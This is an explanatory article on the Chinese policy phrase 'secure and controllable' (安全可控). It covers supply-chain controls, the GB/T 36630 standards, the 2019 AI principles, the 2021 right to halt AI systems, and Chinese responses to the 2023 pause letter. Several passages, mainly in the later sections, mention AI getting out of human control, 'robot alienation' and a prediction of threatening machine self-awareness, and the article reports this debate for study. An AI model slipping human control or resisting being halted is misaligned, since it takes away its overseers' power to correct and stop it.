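# The "secure and controllable" (安全可控) principle in Chinese AI governance

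## What the phrase means and how Chinese policy used it before 2019

"Secure and controllable" (安全可控, ānquán kěkòng) is the fifth of eight principles for artificial intelligence that a Chinese government expert committee issued on 17 June 2019. It calls for AI systems to become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. Chinese officials had already used the phrase for at least a decade, mainly about foreign computers, chips and software, and that earlier use is much of the reason the 2019 text is hard to interpret.

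The first half, 安全, is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety (no accidental harm) and security (no hostile interference). It can describe a bridge that stays up or a network that keeps spies out. Translators have to choose one meaning in English, which is why some write "safe and controllable" instead of "secure and controllable."

The second half of the phrase, 可控, means "can be controlled", without specifying by whom. Chinese policy uses it in three senses. Supply-chain control means that a buyer, or the state behind the buyer, controls the supply of a technology, so that a bank, for example, can keep running its servers even if the manufacturer's government objects. Control of social effects means that the authorities can keep a technology's effects on jobs, privacy or public order within bounds. Operator control means that a human operator can direct a machine, correct it and switch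 it off. A technology can easily be controllable in one sense but not another. An imported robot with a dependable off switch gives its operator control but gives its buyer very little control over the supply chain, while a chip designed and made entirely in China may run a program that nobody can stop.

A related phrase, 自主可控 (zìzhǔ kěkòng), "self-reliant and controllable", has a narrower meaning: technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Chinese leaders now apply it to AI as well. According to Xinhua's report (2025) on a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, Xi Jinping called for a "self-reliant and controllable" system of basic AI hardware and software in the same sentence in which he called for mastering high-end chips. But 安全可控 can mean the same thing. In June 2019, the month of the AI principles, the brokerage Southwest Securities (2019)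 told investors that 安全可控 could become the computer sector's biggest investment theme for two to three years. It used the phrase to mean Chinese processors and operating systems, and noted that China's self-sufficiency in integrated circuits was only 13 percent in 2018. A broker's note is not policy, but it shows how a Chinese business reader would have understood the phrase.

### Which documents bind

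How much the phrase matters also depends on where it appears. A law comes from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee and binds everyone, but its terms are often too general to apply directly. Ministries and regulators add detail through rules, which bind organisations in their field and may not contradict the law. National standards rank below these. The "T" in the label GB/T stands for *tuījiàn* ("recommended"), and nobody has to follow such a standard unless a law, a rule, a contract or a large customer requires it. A set of principles from an expert committee is weaker still, because nobody enforces it or penalises those who ignore it. Its influence depends on whether ministries later copy it into a stronger document.

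In practice, the line between recommended and required standards is blurred. *The Encryption Debate in China* (Laskai and Segal, 2019) reported that TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, had issued nearly 300 standards over several years. Most were voluntary, but the Cybersecurity Law or an older procurement scheme could require certain sectors to adopt them. Officials also cited breaches of a non-binding 2018 standard on personal data during audits and investigations, which gave companies a good reason to comply.

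### Foreign suppliers and the 2014 banking rules

Chinese worry about foreign suppliers predates June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, disclosed US surveillance programmes. Under the procurement scheme just mentioned, which dates from 2007, the Ministry of Public Security graded computer systems from one to five by the harm their failure could do. Operators at level three or above had to use Chinese technology for core systems. Laskai and Segal cite an industry estimate that the scheme covered $35 to $40 billion of the nearly $60 billion China spent on information technology in 2010. *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (The China Project, 2017) recounts that Chinese commentators were mockingly calling Cisco, IBM, Google, Qualcomm, Intel, Apple, Oracle and Microsoft the "Eight Guardian Warriors" even before the leaks.

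Snowden's disclosures gave these commentators their evidence, and "secure and controllable" became a widespread policy priority. Xi stated the underlying complaint in a 2016 speech, describing China as "under others' control in core technologies of key fields". In this usage, a technology is controllable if nobody else controls it, regardless of whether it behaves predictably.

In September 2014, rules for the technology that Chinese banks buy turned the phrase into specific requirements. Certain hardware and software had to be based on domestic intellectual property and have a "controllable" supply chain. Products had to use encryption certified by the Chinese government. Suppliers had to run research and service centres in China. They were most alarmed by having to deposit their source code (the human-readable text of a program) with the banking regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations,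 an American think tank, cited a *New York Times* report that 75 percent of the technology products banks used would have to count as "secure and controllable" by 2019.

Some of these requirements concern security in the narrow sense, since an inspector with source code can look for back doors. But the demand for domestic intellectual property concerns who owns a product, and a Chinese product can have as many vulnerabilities as a foreign one. Foreign firms feared losing both their trade secrets and the market. Trade groups said "secure and controllable" suppliers effectively meant Chinese companies, according to a press summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

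In March 2015 American representatives circulated a document at the World Trade Organization questioning the rules. The following month the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, met Premier Li Keqiang, and the Chinese government soon announced that it would suspend them. But by October 2015 China's insurance regulator had put the same phrase into its own draft rules. Laskai and Segal describe similar earlier episodes. In 1999 the government required approval for all encryption products, then in March 2000 narrowed this to products whose core function was encryption. In 2003 it ordered every wireless device sold in China to support a Chinese standard, but dropped the order after Intel threatened to stop shipping chips and Washington threatened a trade case. Foreign pressure could stop a particular rule but did much less to change the aim behind it.

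### "Controllable" and "trustworthy" in the laws of 2015 and 2016

While the banking rules were suspended, the legislature wrote the phrase into law. Article 25 of the National Security Law of July 2015 commits the state to making core network technologies, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important sectors "secure and controllable" (安全可控). Article 24 uses 自主可控 for strategic high technology. The law thus distinguishes the two expressions, treating self-reliance as a goal for research and industry and "secure and controllable" as a condition that networks and data should meet. Neither article sets requirements for companies.

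The Cybersecurity Law of November 2016, which the legislature amended in 2025 to add an article on AI, uses different wording. Article 16 of the original text directs governments to promote "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信) network products and services. This wording is more favorable to foreign suppliers, because a buyer can trust a foreign product without having any control over its maker.

The change of word made little difference. The same law requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to put purchases that might affect national security through a government review. In February 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules that made "security and controllability" the basic criteria for that review. Reviewers were to consider the risk that outsiders could illegally control, disturb or interrupt a product, risks to personal data,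 and any other danger to national security or the public interest. The China Project quoted *China Daily* as reporting that a product which failed would be off limits to Party bodies, government departments and key industries. The regulator's draft thus restored the word that the legislature had avoided in Article 16, and it could affect a company's sales more than that article could.

### GB/T 36630: how to score a processor

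None of these documents gave a way to measure controllability. TC260 addressed this with GB/T 36630, a series of recommended standards published on 17 September 2018 and in force from 1 April 2019. Its five parts cover general principles, processors, operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers, the last in *GB/T 36630.5-2018* (2018).

Part 1, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), explains the concept through three user rights. The right to control data means the supplier does not obtain the user's data without authorisation. The right to control the product means the supplier does not operate or manipulate it over the network without authorisation. The right to choose products means the supplier does not exploit the user's dependence, for instance by withdrawing reasonable technical support, forcing updates or maliciously cutting off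 supply. Chinese documents rarely make clear who is supposed to have control, but this one identifies the user as the controller and the supplier as the threat.

An evaluation starts when a user applies for one, such as a state-owned company that wants to know how a processor rates. The evaluator and the manufacturer agree on which samples, documents and other evidence the manufacturer will provide. The evaluator checks that these are sufficient and assembles a team, with outside experts if necessary. It then settles the method and timetable, carries out the work on site, and analyses the results.

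Scoring begins with any "priority" items, which Part 1 allows. A product that fails one gets zero points and is not examined further. For processors, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.2-2018* (2018) makes intellectual property the priority item. The supplier must lawfully own or use the relevant rights, and the processor scores zero if a court has found infringement that the supplier has not properly dealt with. Since lawful use is enough, a manufacturer working under a foreign licence can pass. This requirement is milder than the one for "indigenous" intellectual property in the 2014 banking rules.

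A processor that passes the preliminary test is then scored in three areas: research, development and production; the supply chain; and after-sale service. The supply chain score covers whether the manufacturer can keep delivering, whether its core team is stable, whether its own key components are controllable, and whether the evaluator can trace each link. The service score includes how the supplier handles the user's data, from collection to destruction. Operating systems have no preliminary test. The Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.3-2018* (2018) lists eight indicators for them, including the transparency of the design and whether the evaluator can reproduce the product.

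The processor standard measures dependence. Its introduction excludes the product's security functions and security performance, and refers readers to other standards for those. A weakly defended chip from a dependable domestic supplier could therefore do better than a well-defended chip from a company exposed to export controls. The named drafting organisations fit that emphasis. They include state laboratories, universities and the Chinese chip companies Loongson, Zhaoxin, Phytium and Hygon, but not Intel or AMD.

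Foreign companies had seen drafts two years earlier, and TC260 published its log of comments. *The Wall Street Journal* (2016) reported the exchanges. Microsoft objected that sharing source code proves only that source code exists, and offered supervised viewing at a centre in Beijing instead. The committee's staff marked this "not accepted". Intel asked what was meant by ranking products higher if "politics" could not disrupt their development and delivery. The staff marked that comment "partially accepted" and kept a political criterion in the next draft. IBM wanted commercial cloud services treated differently from government ones, and the staff replied that many sectors affect social stability and the public interest.

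Guo Qiquan, chief engineer of the Ministry of Public Security's network security bureau, wrote that the big trend was a shift to domestic production. "But it can't be written that way," he added, "so one calls it independent and controllable." The staff marked his suggestion "approved". Publicly, the government said its rules treated domestic and foreign firms alike, and the internet regulator's spokesman called the contrary view a misunderstanding. Guo spoke for only one ministry, and the published standard includes user protections unrelated to a supplier's nationality. But he had no reason to help the foreign companies, and his comment confirmed the core of their case.

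In its *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016), the European Chamber, a business lobby, asked whether the recommended standards would become mandatory in practice for state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure, and whether standards for more kinds of product would follow. It also wanted the requirements to disclose source code and store data in China removed. No public reply from TC260 is known. The 2018 series did add general-purpose computers, which the drafts the Chamber reviewed had not covered, but the question of whether the standards would be mandatory in practice remained unanswered. That July, in its *Comments to TC260 on the Security Controls of Critical Information Infrastructure* (2018), the Chamber objected that many provisions of another TC260 draft went beyond what higher-level legislation required.

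### The phrase moves to AI

By then the government was already using the same vocabulary for AI, but with a different concern in mind. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*), a programme for making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is an instruction to ministries and provincial governments and creates no direct duties for companies. It uses the word 可控 three times.

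The first passage follows a warning that AI might disrupt employment, law and social ethics, privacy, and the norms of international relations. The State Council therefore calls on government to take precautions and "ensure the secure, reliable and controllable development of AI" (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展). The second is a slogan about research strategy, in which China is to lead in theory, hold the high ground in technology and be "secure and controllable in application" (应用上安全可控). In the third, on supervision, the State Council names employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one, and wants AI's development kept "within a secure and controllable range" (安全可控范围内).

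The phrase is vague, but two of the three uses of 可控 in the State Council's plan concern the authorities' control of AI's social effects. The State Council was also worried about dependence on foreign technology, and the plan lists gaps in high-end chips, key equipment and core algorithms, but that list does not use the word 可控. The plan contains little about operators' control of AI systems. The closest it comes is a call for international research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化), an unexplained term that suggests machines turning against their makers. "Human in the loop" also appears, but as a way to get better results by combining human and machine intelligence, not as a safeguard. A more practical goal was for China to be able to assess and manage AI safety by 2025, an aim repeated in the fifth principle.

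Xi used the formula himself on 31 October 2018, at a Politburo study session on AI. *Translation: Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (DigiChina, 2018) translates the official Xinhua account. Xi called for more work on the potential risks of AI, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". Earlier in the speech, he called for critical and core AI technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands". He therefore addressed both supply-chain control and the control of risk, but in separate sentences and different words, and he used "controllable" when discussing risk. He did not say who should have control, or whether the risk came from the technology's users or from the machines themselves.

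The expert committee took this wording more or less directly from the State Council's plan. The plan had created an office at the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry it out, and that office set up the committee. In the preamble to its 2019 principles, the committee repeated the plan's three adjectives in the same order, 安全可靠可控 ("secure, reliable and controllable").

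## The 2019 principle and the 2021 ethical norms

The expert committee that wrote the 2019 Principles had seven members, none of them regulators. Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University, chaired it. Zeng Yi came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huang Tiejun from Peking University, Li Renhan from Shanghai University and Gao Qiqi from the East China University of Political Science and Law. The other two were executives at companies that sold AI: Zhou Bowen of JD.com, an online retailer, and Yin Qi of Megvii, which makes facial recognition software.

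The text came out on 17 June 2019, only a few months after the committee was created. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) dates the committee's creation to February, while DigiChina dates it to March. The committee's covering note mentions an online call for suggestions, repeated discussion among experts and consultation with various parties. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. Other Chinese bodies were writing similar documents at the time. In late May, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published its own principles, and an industry alliance released a draft pledge that, as DigiChina noted, also contained the phrase 安全可控.

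The committee wrote that everyone involved in AI development "should" follow its principles, but it set no penalties for ignoring them and assigned nobody to check compliance. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) reported that experts expected the principles to serve as a framework for scientists and lawmakers, which is a more modest purpose than the headline suggests.

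The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, "secure and controllable", shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Controllability appears in both the preamble and the fifth principle. The preamble, which discusses AI in general, makes keeping AI "secure, reliable and controllable" an aim of the whole document, so the principles on fairness and privacy serve it too. The fifth principle covers the properties that "AI systems" should have.

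### The fifth principle, clause by clause

The committee did not define its terms. The table gives their ordinary engineering meanings and applies them to a bank whose software approves or refuses loans automatically.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (透明性) | Outsiders can find out what the system does and what data it uses | The bank tells applicants that software makes the decision and which records it reads |
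| Explainability (可解释性) | Someone can give the reasons for a particular result | A refused applicant learns that irregular income decided the matter |
| Reliability (可靠性) | The system performs as expected every time | Two identical applications get the same answer |
| Controllability (可控性) | People can direct, correct and stop the system | A loan officer can overturn a refusal, and the bank can switch the software off |
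| Auditability (可审核) | An examiner can check past behaviour against evidence | An auditor goes through last year's refusals to look for bias against rural applicants |
| Supervisability (可监督) | Someone can watch the system at work and step in | Staff notice that refusals have doubled overnight and suspend automatic decisions |
| Traceability (可追溯) | Investigators can follow a result back to its origins | Records link a refusal to a version of the model, its training data and the manager who approved it |
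| Trustworthiness (可信赖) | People have good reason to rely on the system | The regulator accepts the software because it has passed repeated checks |
| Robustness (鲁棒性) | The system copes with unusual or faulty input | A mistyped postcode does not turn an approval into a refusal |
| Resistance to tampering (抗干扰性) | Outsiders cannot easily disrupt or mislead the system | A fraudster cannot win approval by changing a few harmless-looking details |
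| Capacity to assess and manage security (安全评估和管控能力) | An organisation has the staff, tests and authority to find dangers and deal with them | The bank tests each new version and can block one that fails |

"Resistance to tampering" follows DigiChina's translation. An English version on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences uses "anti-interference performance", which is closer to the Chinese and covers accidental disturbance as well as deliberate attack. The last item in the table differs from the rest because only an organisation can have it. The committee did not say whether that organisation should be the bank, the software company or the state.

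### What the verbs leave open

The committee wrote that AI systems should "continuously improve" (不断提升) the four qualities from transparency to controllability, and "gradually achieve" (逐步实现) the four from auditability to trustworthiness. This wording calls for progress but sets no minimum level. A bank that goes from explaining 5 percent of its refusals to 6 percent in a year is continuously improving, while one that has explained 95 percent for a decade is not, even though its applicants are much better off.

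The principle also sets no deadline, not even the State Council's 2025 target date for assessing and managing AI safety. It names no responsible party, since the grammatical subject of the main sentence is "AI systems", and a loan program cannot be held to a duty. In the sixth principle, the committee called for an accountability mechanism to clarify who is responsible for what, but left the allocation for later. The committee also gave no order of priority for cases where the qualities conflict. For instance, if the bank publishes exactly how it scores applicants, its loan program becomes more transparent but also easier to cheat.

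The committee used firmer language in other principles. It prohibited the abuse and malicious use of AI in the first, and opposed any theft or leaking of personal information in the fourth. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compared the principles with guidelines, also voluntary, that a European Union expert group issued in the same year. They found that the European group required transparent processes, while the Chinese committee wanted transparency to improve continuously. They saw the same contrast on fairness, because the English version they used called for eliminating prejudice only "as much as possible". The Chinese text does not have that qualifier and reads "eliminate bias and discrimination". Their contrast therefore holds for the fifth principle, where the original Chinese also uses soft verbs, but is weaker for the document as a whole.

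"Gradually" was at least realistic. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, surveyed the technical means then available, and Huang sat on the expert committee. They described four:

- Testing compares a system's outputs with what its designers want. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba had built a platform with more than a dozen methods of attacking and defending neural networks. But testers could never try every possible input.
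- Verification proves mathematically that a property holds for all inputs, for example that a higher income never lowers an applicant's chance of a loan. Exact methods worked only on small networks, and the faster approximate ones raised false alarms.
- Interpretation looks for the reasons behind a result. One popular method builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one and reads the reasons off the simple model.
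- Provenance records the history of the data, the model and its decisions so that auditors can reconstruct what happened. Few researchers had worked on it for AI.

Wu and his co-authors judged such techniques "not yet mature enough for widespread commercial adoption". A strict rule in 2019 that every lender must fully explain its neural network would have banned neural networks from lending. That is a decent defence of "gradually" for explainability and verification, but a poor one for controllability, because switching off a loan program was never technically difficult. Noticing when to switch it off was harder, but a bank could have been told to assign someone to do that.

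### Which kind of control the committee meant

Of the three senses of control in Chinese policy, operator control best fits the fifth principle. The principle describes how a system behaves and whether people can inspect it. It does not mention foreign suppliers, so a bank could satisfy every clause with a model that runs on American chips. By contrast, GB/T 36630 includes supply-chain scores, although it uses the same word, 可控. In the seventh principle, the committee encouraged cooperation across borders, which also makes a supply-chain reading unlikely.

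The authorities' control over social effects appears mostly elsewhere, in the preamble, the principles on fairness and inclusion, and perhaps the clause on managing security. A regulator could use supervision and audit as easily as a bank could.

The committee put its one sentence about more advanced AI in the eighth principle, "agile governance", which mainly concerns how government should keep up with the technology. Readers might have expected the fifth principle, with its word "controllable", to deal with machines that escape human direction. The committee called for continued research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity, but it set no limit on building such systems. At least one member, Li Renhan, seems not to have been very worried. "AI is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think," he told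 *China Daily* in the interview that Zhang reported, adding that regulators should leave room for exploration.

### The right to halt a system in the 2021 Ethical Norms

On 25 September 2021 the committee published a longer document, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (新一代人工智能伦理规范), to refine and implement the 2019 Principles. It has six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The fourth basic requirement, 确保可控可信 ("ensure controllability and trustworthiness"), is the nearest equivalent to 安全可控, a phrase that does not appear in the document.

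In the norms, the committee finally said what control consists of. The Chinese text gives people the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI at any time (有权随时退出与人工智能的交互), and to halt the operation of an AI system at any time (有权随时中止人工智能系统的运行). AI must be "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

The two main English translations render the verb 中止 differently. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "terminate". *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, uses "suspend". "Suspend" is better, since Chinese legal drafters normally write 终止 when they mean a permanent end. The AGORA version also adds the word "meaningful" to the Chinese text's reference to human control.

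It is less clear who holds these rights, because the committee wrote 人类, "humans" or "humankind". An applicant can plausibly opt out of the loan software and ask for a human loan officer, but a bank is unlikely to let one applicant switch the software off for everyone. The articles on suppliers help a little. Under Article 16, suppliers should inform users that a product contains AI and offer a simple way to leave the AI mode. Under Article 17, they should monitor their systems, prepare emergency procedures and be ready to help the "relevant parties" intervene lawfully. These duties are more definite than anything in the fifth principle, because a supplier can tell what it should do.

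Article 12 repeats the fifth principle's list for developers and adds that systems should become understandable, resilient and adaptive, and gradually verifiable and predictable. Like the 2019 principles, the norms use soft verbs and lack enforcement provisions. CSET points out that the committee specified neither how the norms would be enforced nor any punishment for violating them. Other organisations "may" write their own more detailed rules.

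A right to halt a running system does not limit the development of new ones. The bank can switch off its loan model on Friday and start training a more powerful one on Monday without infringing anyone's right to halt. The right protects people only if somebody notices the problem in time and the switch still works. A limit on development applies before a system is built, and might forbid certain kinds of system or require developers to demonstrate some degree of safety before training one. The 2023 pause letter proposed such a limit.

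The committee came closest to such a limit in Article 10, where it tells developers not to engage in AI research and development that violates ethics. But the article is about self-discipline, with developers reviewing their own work, and it names no type of system or level of capability. The words "always under human control" could also imply a limit, since building a future system arguably breaks the norm if nobody can show that the system would stay under control. The committee did not draw this inference, though it is a reasonable one.

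### Are the principles too vague to guide anyone?

*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German think tank on China, found a large gap between broad ethical principles and the standards, laws and company procedures needed to apply them. The gap exists in other countries too, but the report considered it especially wide in China, where the Communist Party relies on AI for surveillance. Few companies had turned their commitments into procedures. Megvii, which had an executive on the expert committee, was one of the few with its own ethics committee, but one person listed as a member of that ethics committee said he had never joined it. Fung and Etienne went further and wrote that the principles "are not paths to regulation".

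The reply is that principles are a first step toward rules. Zeng Yi, in Liu's report, expected "more concrete ways" of applying them in the AI pilot zones of Beijing and Shanghai. Wu and his co-authors expected regulations and standards to follow as the technology improved. A year after the principles were published, Xue Lan said that more companies had issued internal policies based on them (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). This is weak evidence that the principles influenced companies, as Xue chaired the committee, and even he thought companies should do more.

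Better evidence came in March 2026, when ten government departments issued trial measures for AI ethics review. The measures repeat the 2021 heading 确保可控可信 word for word and require reviewers to ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operation. A review committee can refuse a project, so Fung and Etienne were too pessimistic about where the vocabulary could lead. It is less clear whether the principles caused the later rules. The departments listed a science law and more recent ethics policies as their legal basis and named neither of the expert committee's documents, and they would probably have issued rules on AI ethics anyway.

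The critics were right on the narrower question of guidance. A bank in 2019 could not have learned from the fifth principle how well its software had to explain a refusal, or by when.

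## Chinese reactions to the 2023 call to pause AI training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, proposed the kind of limit on development that the expert committee had avoided. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

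The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could keep selling their existing systems, and that the pause would affect only the few developers able to train anything bigger. Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the institute suggested measuring the computation used in a training run.

The letter's central condition is that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the "risks will be manageable". This is close to the Chinese language of controllability. The signatories complained that not even the creators of the newest models could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. They wanted research to concentrate on making existing systems transparent, interpretable, robust and trustworthy, among other things. The fifth principle has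 an equivalent for each of those four words.

The two texts differ over timing. The fifth principle allows a laboratory to train a model that it cannot yet control well, provided that control improves during the process. Under the letter, the laboratory must first justify its confidence, with stronger justification for more powerful systems.

### How rarely the phrase came up

Despite this overlap, Chinese commentators seem to have very rarely cited the 2019 Principles or used the phrase 安全可控. On 12 May the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* (2023) ran an interview with Zeng Yi, a member of the expert committee, beside a long article on the risks of large models. The Chinese text discusses AI getting out of control (失控) and humans keeping control of it (掌控), but does not use 安全可控. Zeng called for ethical principles, norms and legislation but did not mention the principles he had helped to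 write.

*Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), an opinion piece in the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily, cites the Asilomar AI Principles, a foreign set of 23 guidelines from 2017, and adds that more than 100 sets of principles and similar documents had followed. It does not name the Chinese government's own principles.

The older, supply-chain vocabulary was still in use. *China's tech firms, govt require more cooperation* (Cheng, 2023) reported that in the week of the letter, a technology executive at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, asked the government to help build an "independent and controllable" platform of AI software and hardware. The executive wanted China to speed up its work on large models. So the Chinese debate about whether people could control advanced AI mostly used other terms. The main exception was a diplomat's speech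 in July.

### The case for a pause

The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Zeng Yi, whom it identifies as lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles and not as a member of the government's committee. In the *Wenhui Daily* interview, he argued that AI companies were all building large models but few explained how they would prevent the risks. He said generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become real within weeks, and that people who were not ready for these risks had already begun experimenting, too early and too aggressively. He thought a six-month pause would give them time to think and to deal with some of the problems.

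Zeng also thought that six months was too short to think the risks through and guard against them. He still defended a six-month pause as worth trying, since some preparation was much better than none. That is a reasonable case for starting a pause, but he did not tell the newspaper what should happen if the risks were still unsolved when it ended.

He described current models as information-processing tools that only look intelligent, and worried that people would use them to spread falsehoods or let them make decisions that a machine cannot be responsible for. His argument did not depend on GPT-4 being able to escape human direction. When the interviewer asked whether humans could always keep control of AI, he replied that they had no choice but to try, through ethical and safety frameworks, testing and responsible deployment. He also wanted people to be able to choose whether to use AI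 at all, much as the committee had written in its 2021 norms.

Other signatories had a variety of reasons, some only loosely connected with training. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes several of them:

- Cai thought that humanity had only "a couple of years" before AI outgrew its expectations, and that nobody should simply pray for a smarter AI to have compassion for humans.
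- Zhang hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on language models, was concerned about jobs, and did not agree with everything in the letter.
- Zhao, of the company Tricorder, saw danger in researchers having ChatGPT grade papers about chatbots, because it meant that people were already letting AI judge human work.
- Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, said the university would ask students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy.

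Ngan's one-semester pause was on using an existing product, which the institute's proposal would have left on the market. Of the reasons quoted, only Cai's is mainly about AI becoming more powerful than people can handle.

Some state newspapers were surprisingly sympathetic to the letter. The China Daily piece called for pressing a "suspension button" for giant AI systems, as the only way to stop high-tech systems "from becoming uncontrollable". This is the clearest Chinese argument for halting development on grounds of controllability. *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (Gong, 2023) judged the letter imperfect but correct in spirit, and called for more attention to regulation and law "before it's too late". It appeared in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of the ministry behind the expert committee. Both pieces were in English and so mainly addressed foreign readers.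 They show that editors considered support for a pause acceptable, but not that the government supported one.

### The case against

China Daily (2023) reported the opposite view in the article's photo caption, which said that on 30 March leading Chinese technology companies had opposed a pause or slowdown and promised more work on responsible AI instead.

In theory, these companies had little to lose from a pause. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology, wrote on Weibo that China was "two years away" from GPT-4's level, according to Jiang in the South China Morning Post. If he was right, a six-month pause would have ended well before any Chinese developer reached that level. Western critics, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued that a pause would only benefit China (Fortune, 2023).

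Zhou opposed the pause. China Daily reported his view that failing to develop such models would be the biggest security risk, because they would raise productivity and make countries more competitive. He also thought it too early to worry about the dangers. In Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), he added that the potential risks of GPT-5 would not affect China's work on its own model. *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023) reported that only five weeks earlier, Zhou had predicted that within two or three years ChatGPT would probably develop a self-awareness that threatened the human race. That prediction would be a reason to worry early, contrary to his advice, even if he believed it would be worse to let only rivals have the technology.

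Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, was more careful. In a speech on 26 May he spoke mainly about the benefits of large models, but also called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #1* that this was the first such public remark it knew of by the head of a major Chinese technology company. Li wanted countries with advanced AI to agree on rules. He also said that a country had to reach the card table before it could influence the game, which is an argument for continuing to develop AI.

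Academics disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Liang Zheng, of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, told *Wenhui Daily* that people had handled the risks of new technology many times and need not worry too much. He compared intelligence to a ball and said large models covered only its surface, far from the core. The newspaper also reported that many technologists saw no emergency because they considered ChatGPT a kind of "high-tech parrot".

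Liang acknowledged the "Collingridge dilemma", in which regulators cannot predict a technology's effects before it exists, but may find it too late or too expensive to act afterwards. He answered that societies had escaped this dilemma by adapting as they went. Carmakers, for instance, fitted brakes before cars sold widely and added airbags about a century later. The signatories could reply that the shared safety protocol they wanted was like the brakes, because it was supposed to come before the next generation of models.

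Zhang Weiqiang, of the AI security company RealAI, rejected talk of self-awareness in the same article, but said that even developers could not accurately predict what their models would produce. RealAI had recently made an image model from Meta fail by adding a small number of deliberately misleading inputs. Huang Tiejun, another member of the expert committee, spoke at a Beijing conference in June. According to Concordia AI, he discussed how hard it would be for humans to control something more intelligent than themselves, and argued that too little was known about building safe AI to end the discussion.

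### Two surveys

Within a week of the letter, a team that included Zeng Yi surveyed 566 people about the proposed pause through an anonymous online questionnaire. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence published the results as *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). A year later, Corvino and Li asked students at Tsinghua and Peking universities about a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI. They recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each one between 3 and 20 yuan. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published their article, *Survey* (2024).

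| | Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence | Corvino and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Up to 4 April 2023 | April 2024 |
| Respondents | 566 people across China | 1,028 students at two elite universities |
| For a pause | 27.39% for systems beyond GPT-4, and another 5.65% for all large models | 35.16% |
| Against | 30.57% | 43.29% |
| Other answers | 29.51% expected no effect | 21% neutral or uncertain |
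| For compulsory rules | 90.81% for a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework | 85.3% for government regulation |

The 2023 figures on the pause add up to 93.12 percent, and the center does not account for the remaining 39 or so people. The online sample cannot measure Chinese public opinion, however many provinces it covers, because people chose whether to take part. More than 92 percent of respondents already knew about giant AI models, and 85 percent had used products based on them. The sample can show that informed Chinese people held a range of views, and their reasons. Supporters worried about opaque models, misuse, unemployment and lack of control. Opponents thought that the benefits outweighed the harm, that development and governance could proceed together, or that a real stop was impossible.

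The center describes 45.71 percent in one sentence as the share of the pause's opponents who worked on large models, and in another as the share of people working on large models who opposed the pause. The second description is almost certainly right, because no whole number of the 173 opponents gives 45.71 percent. A group of 70 large-model workers would fit both this figure (32 of 70) and the center's figure of 81.43 percent for large-model workers who supported a mandatory framework (57 of 70).

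The 90.81 percent figure also calls for some caution, because the question was about models "used in social services" and a respondent could agree without wanting any restriction on training. The question also mentioned no drawbacks or specific rules. Still, 82.66 percent of those who opposed the pause supported the framework, so many respondents evidently saw regulation as an alternative to a pause.

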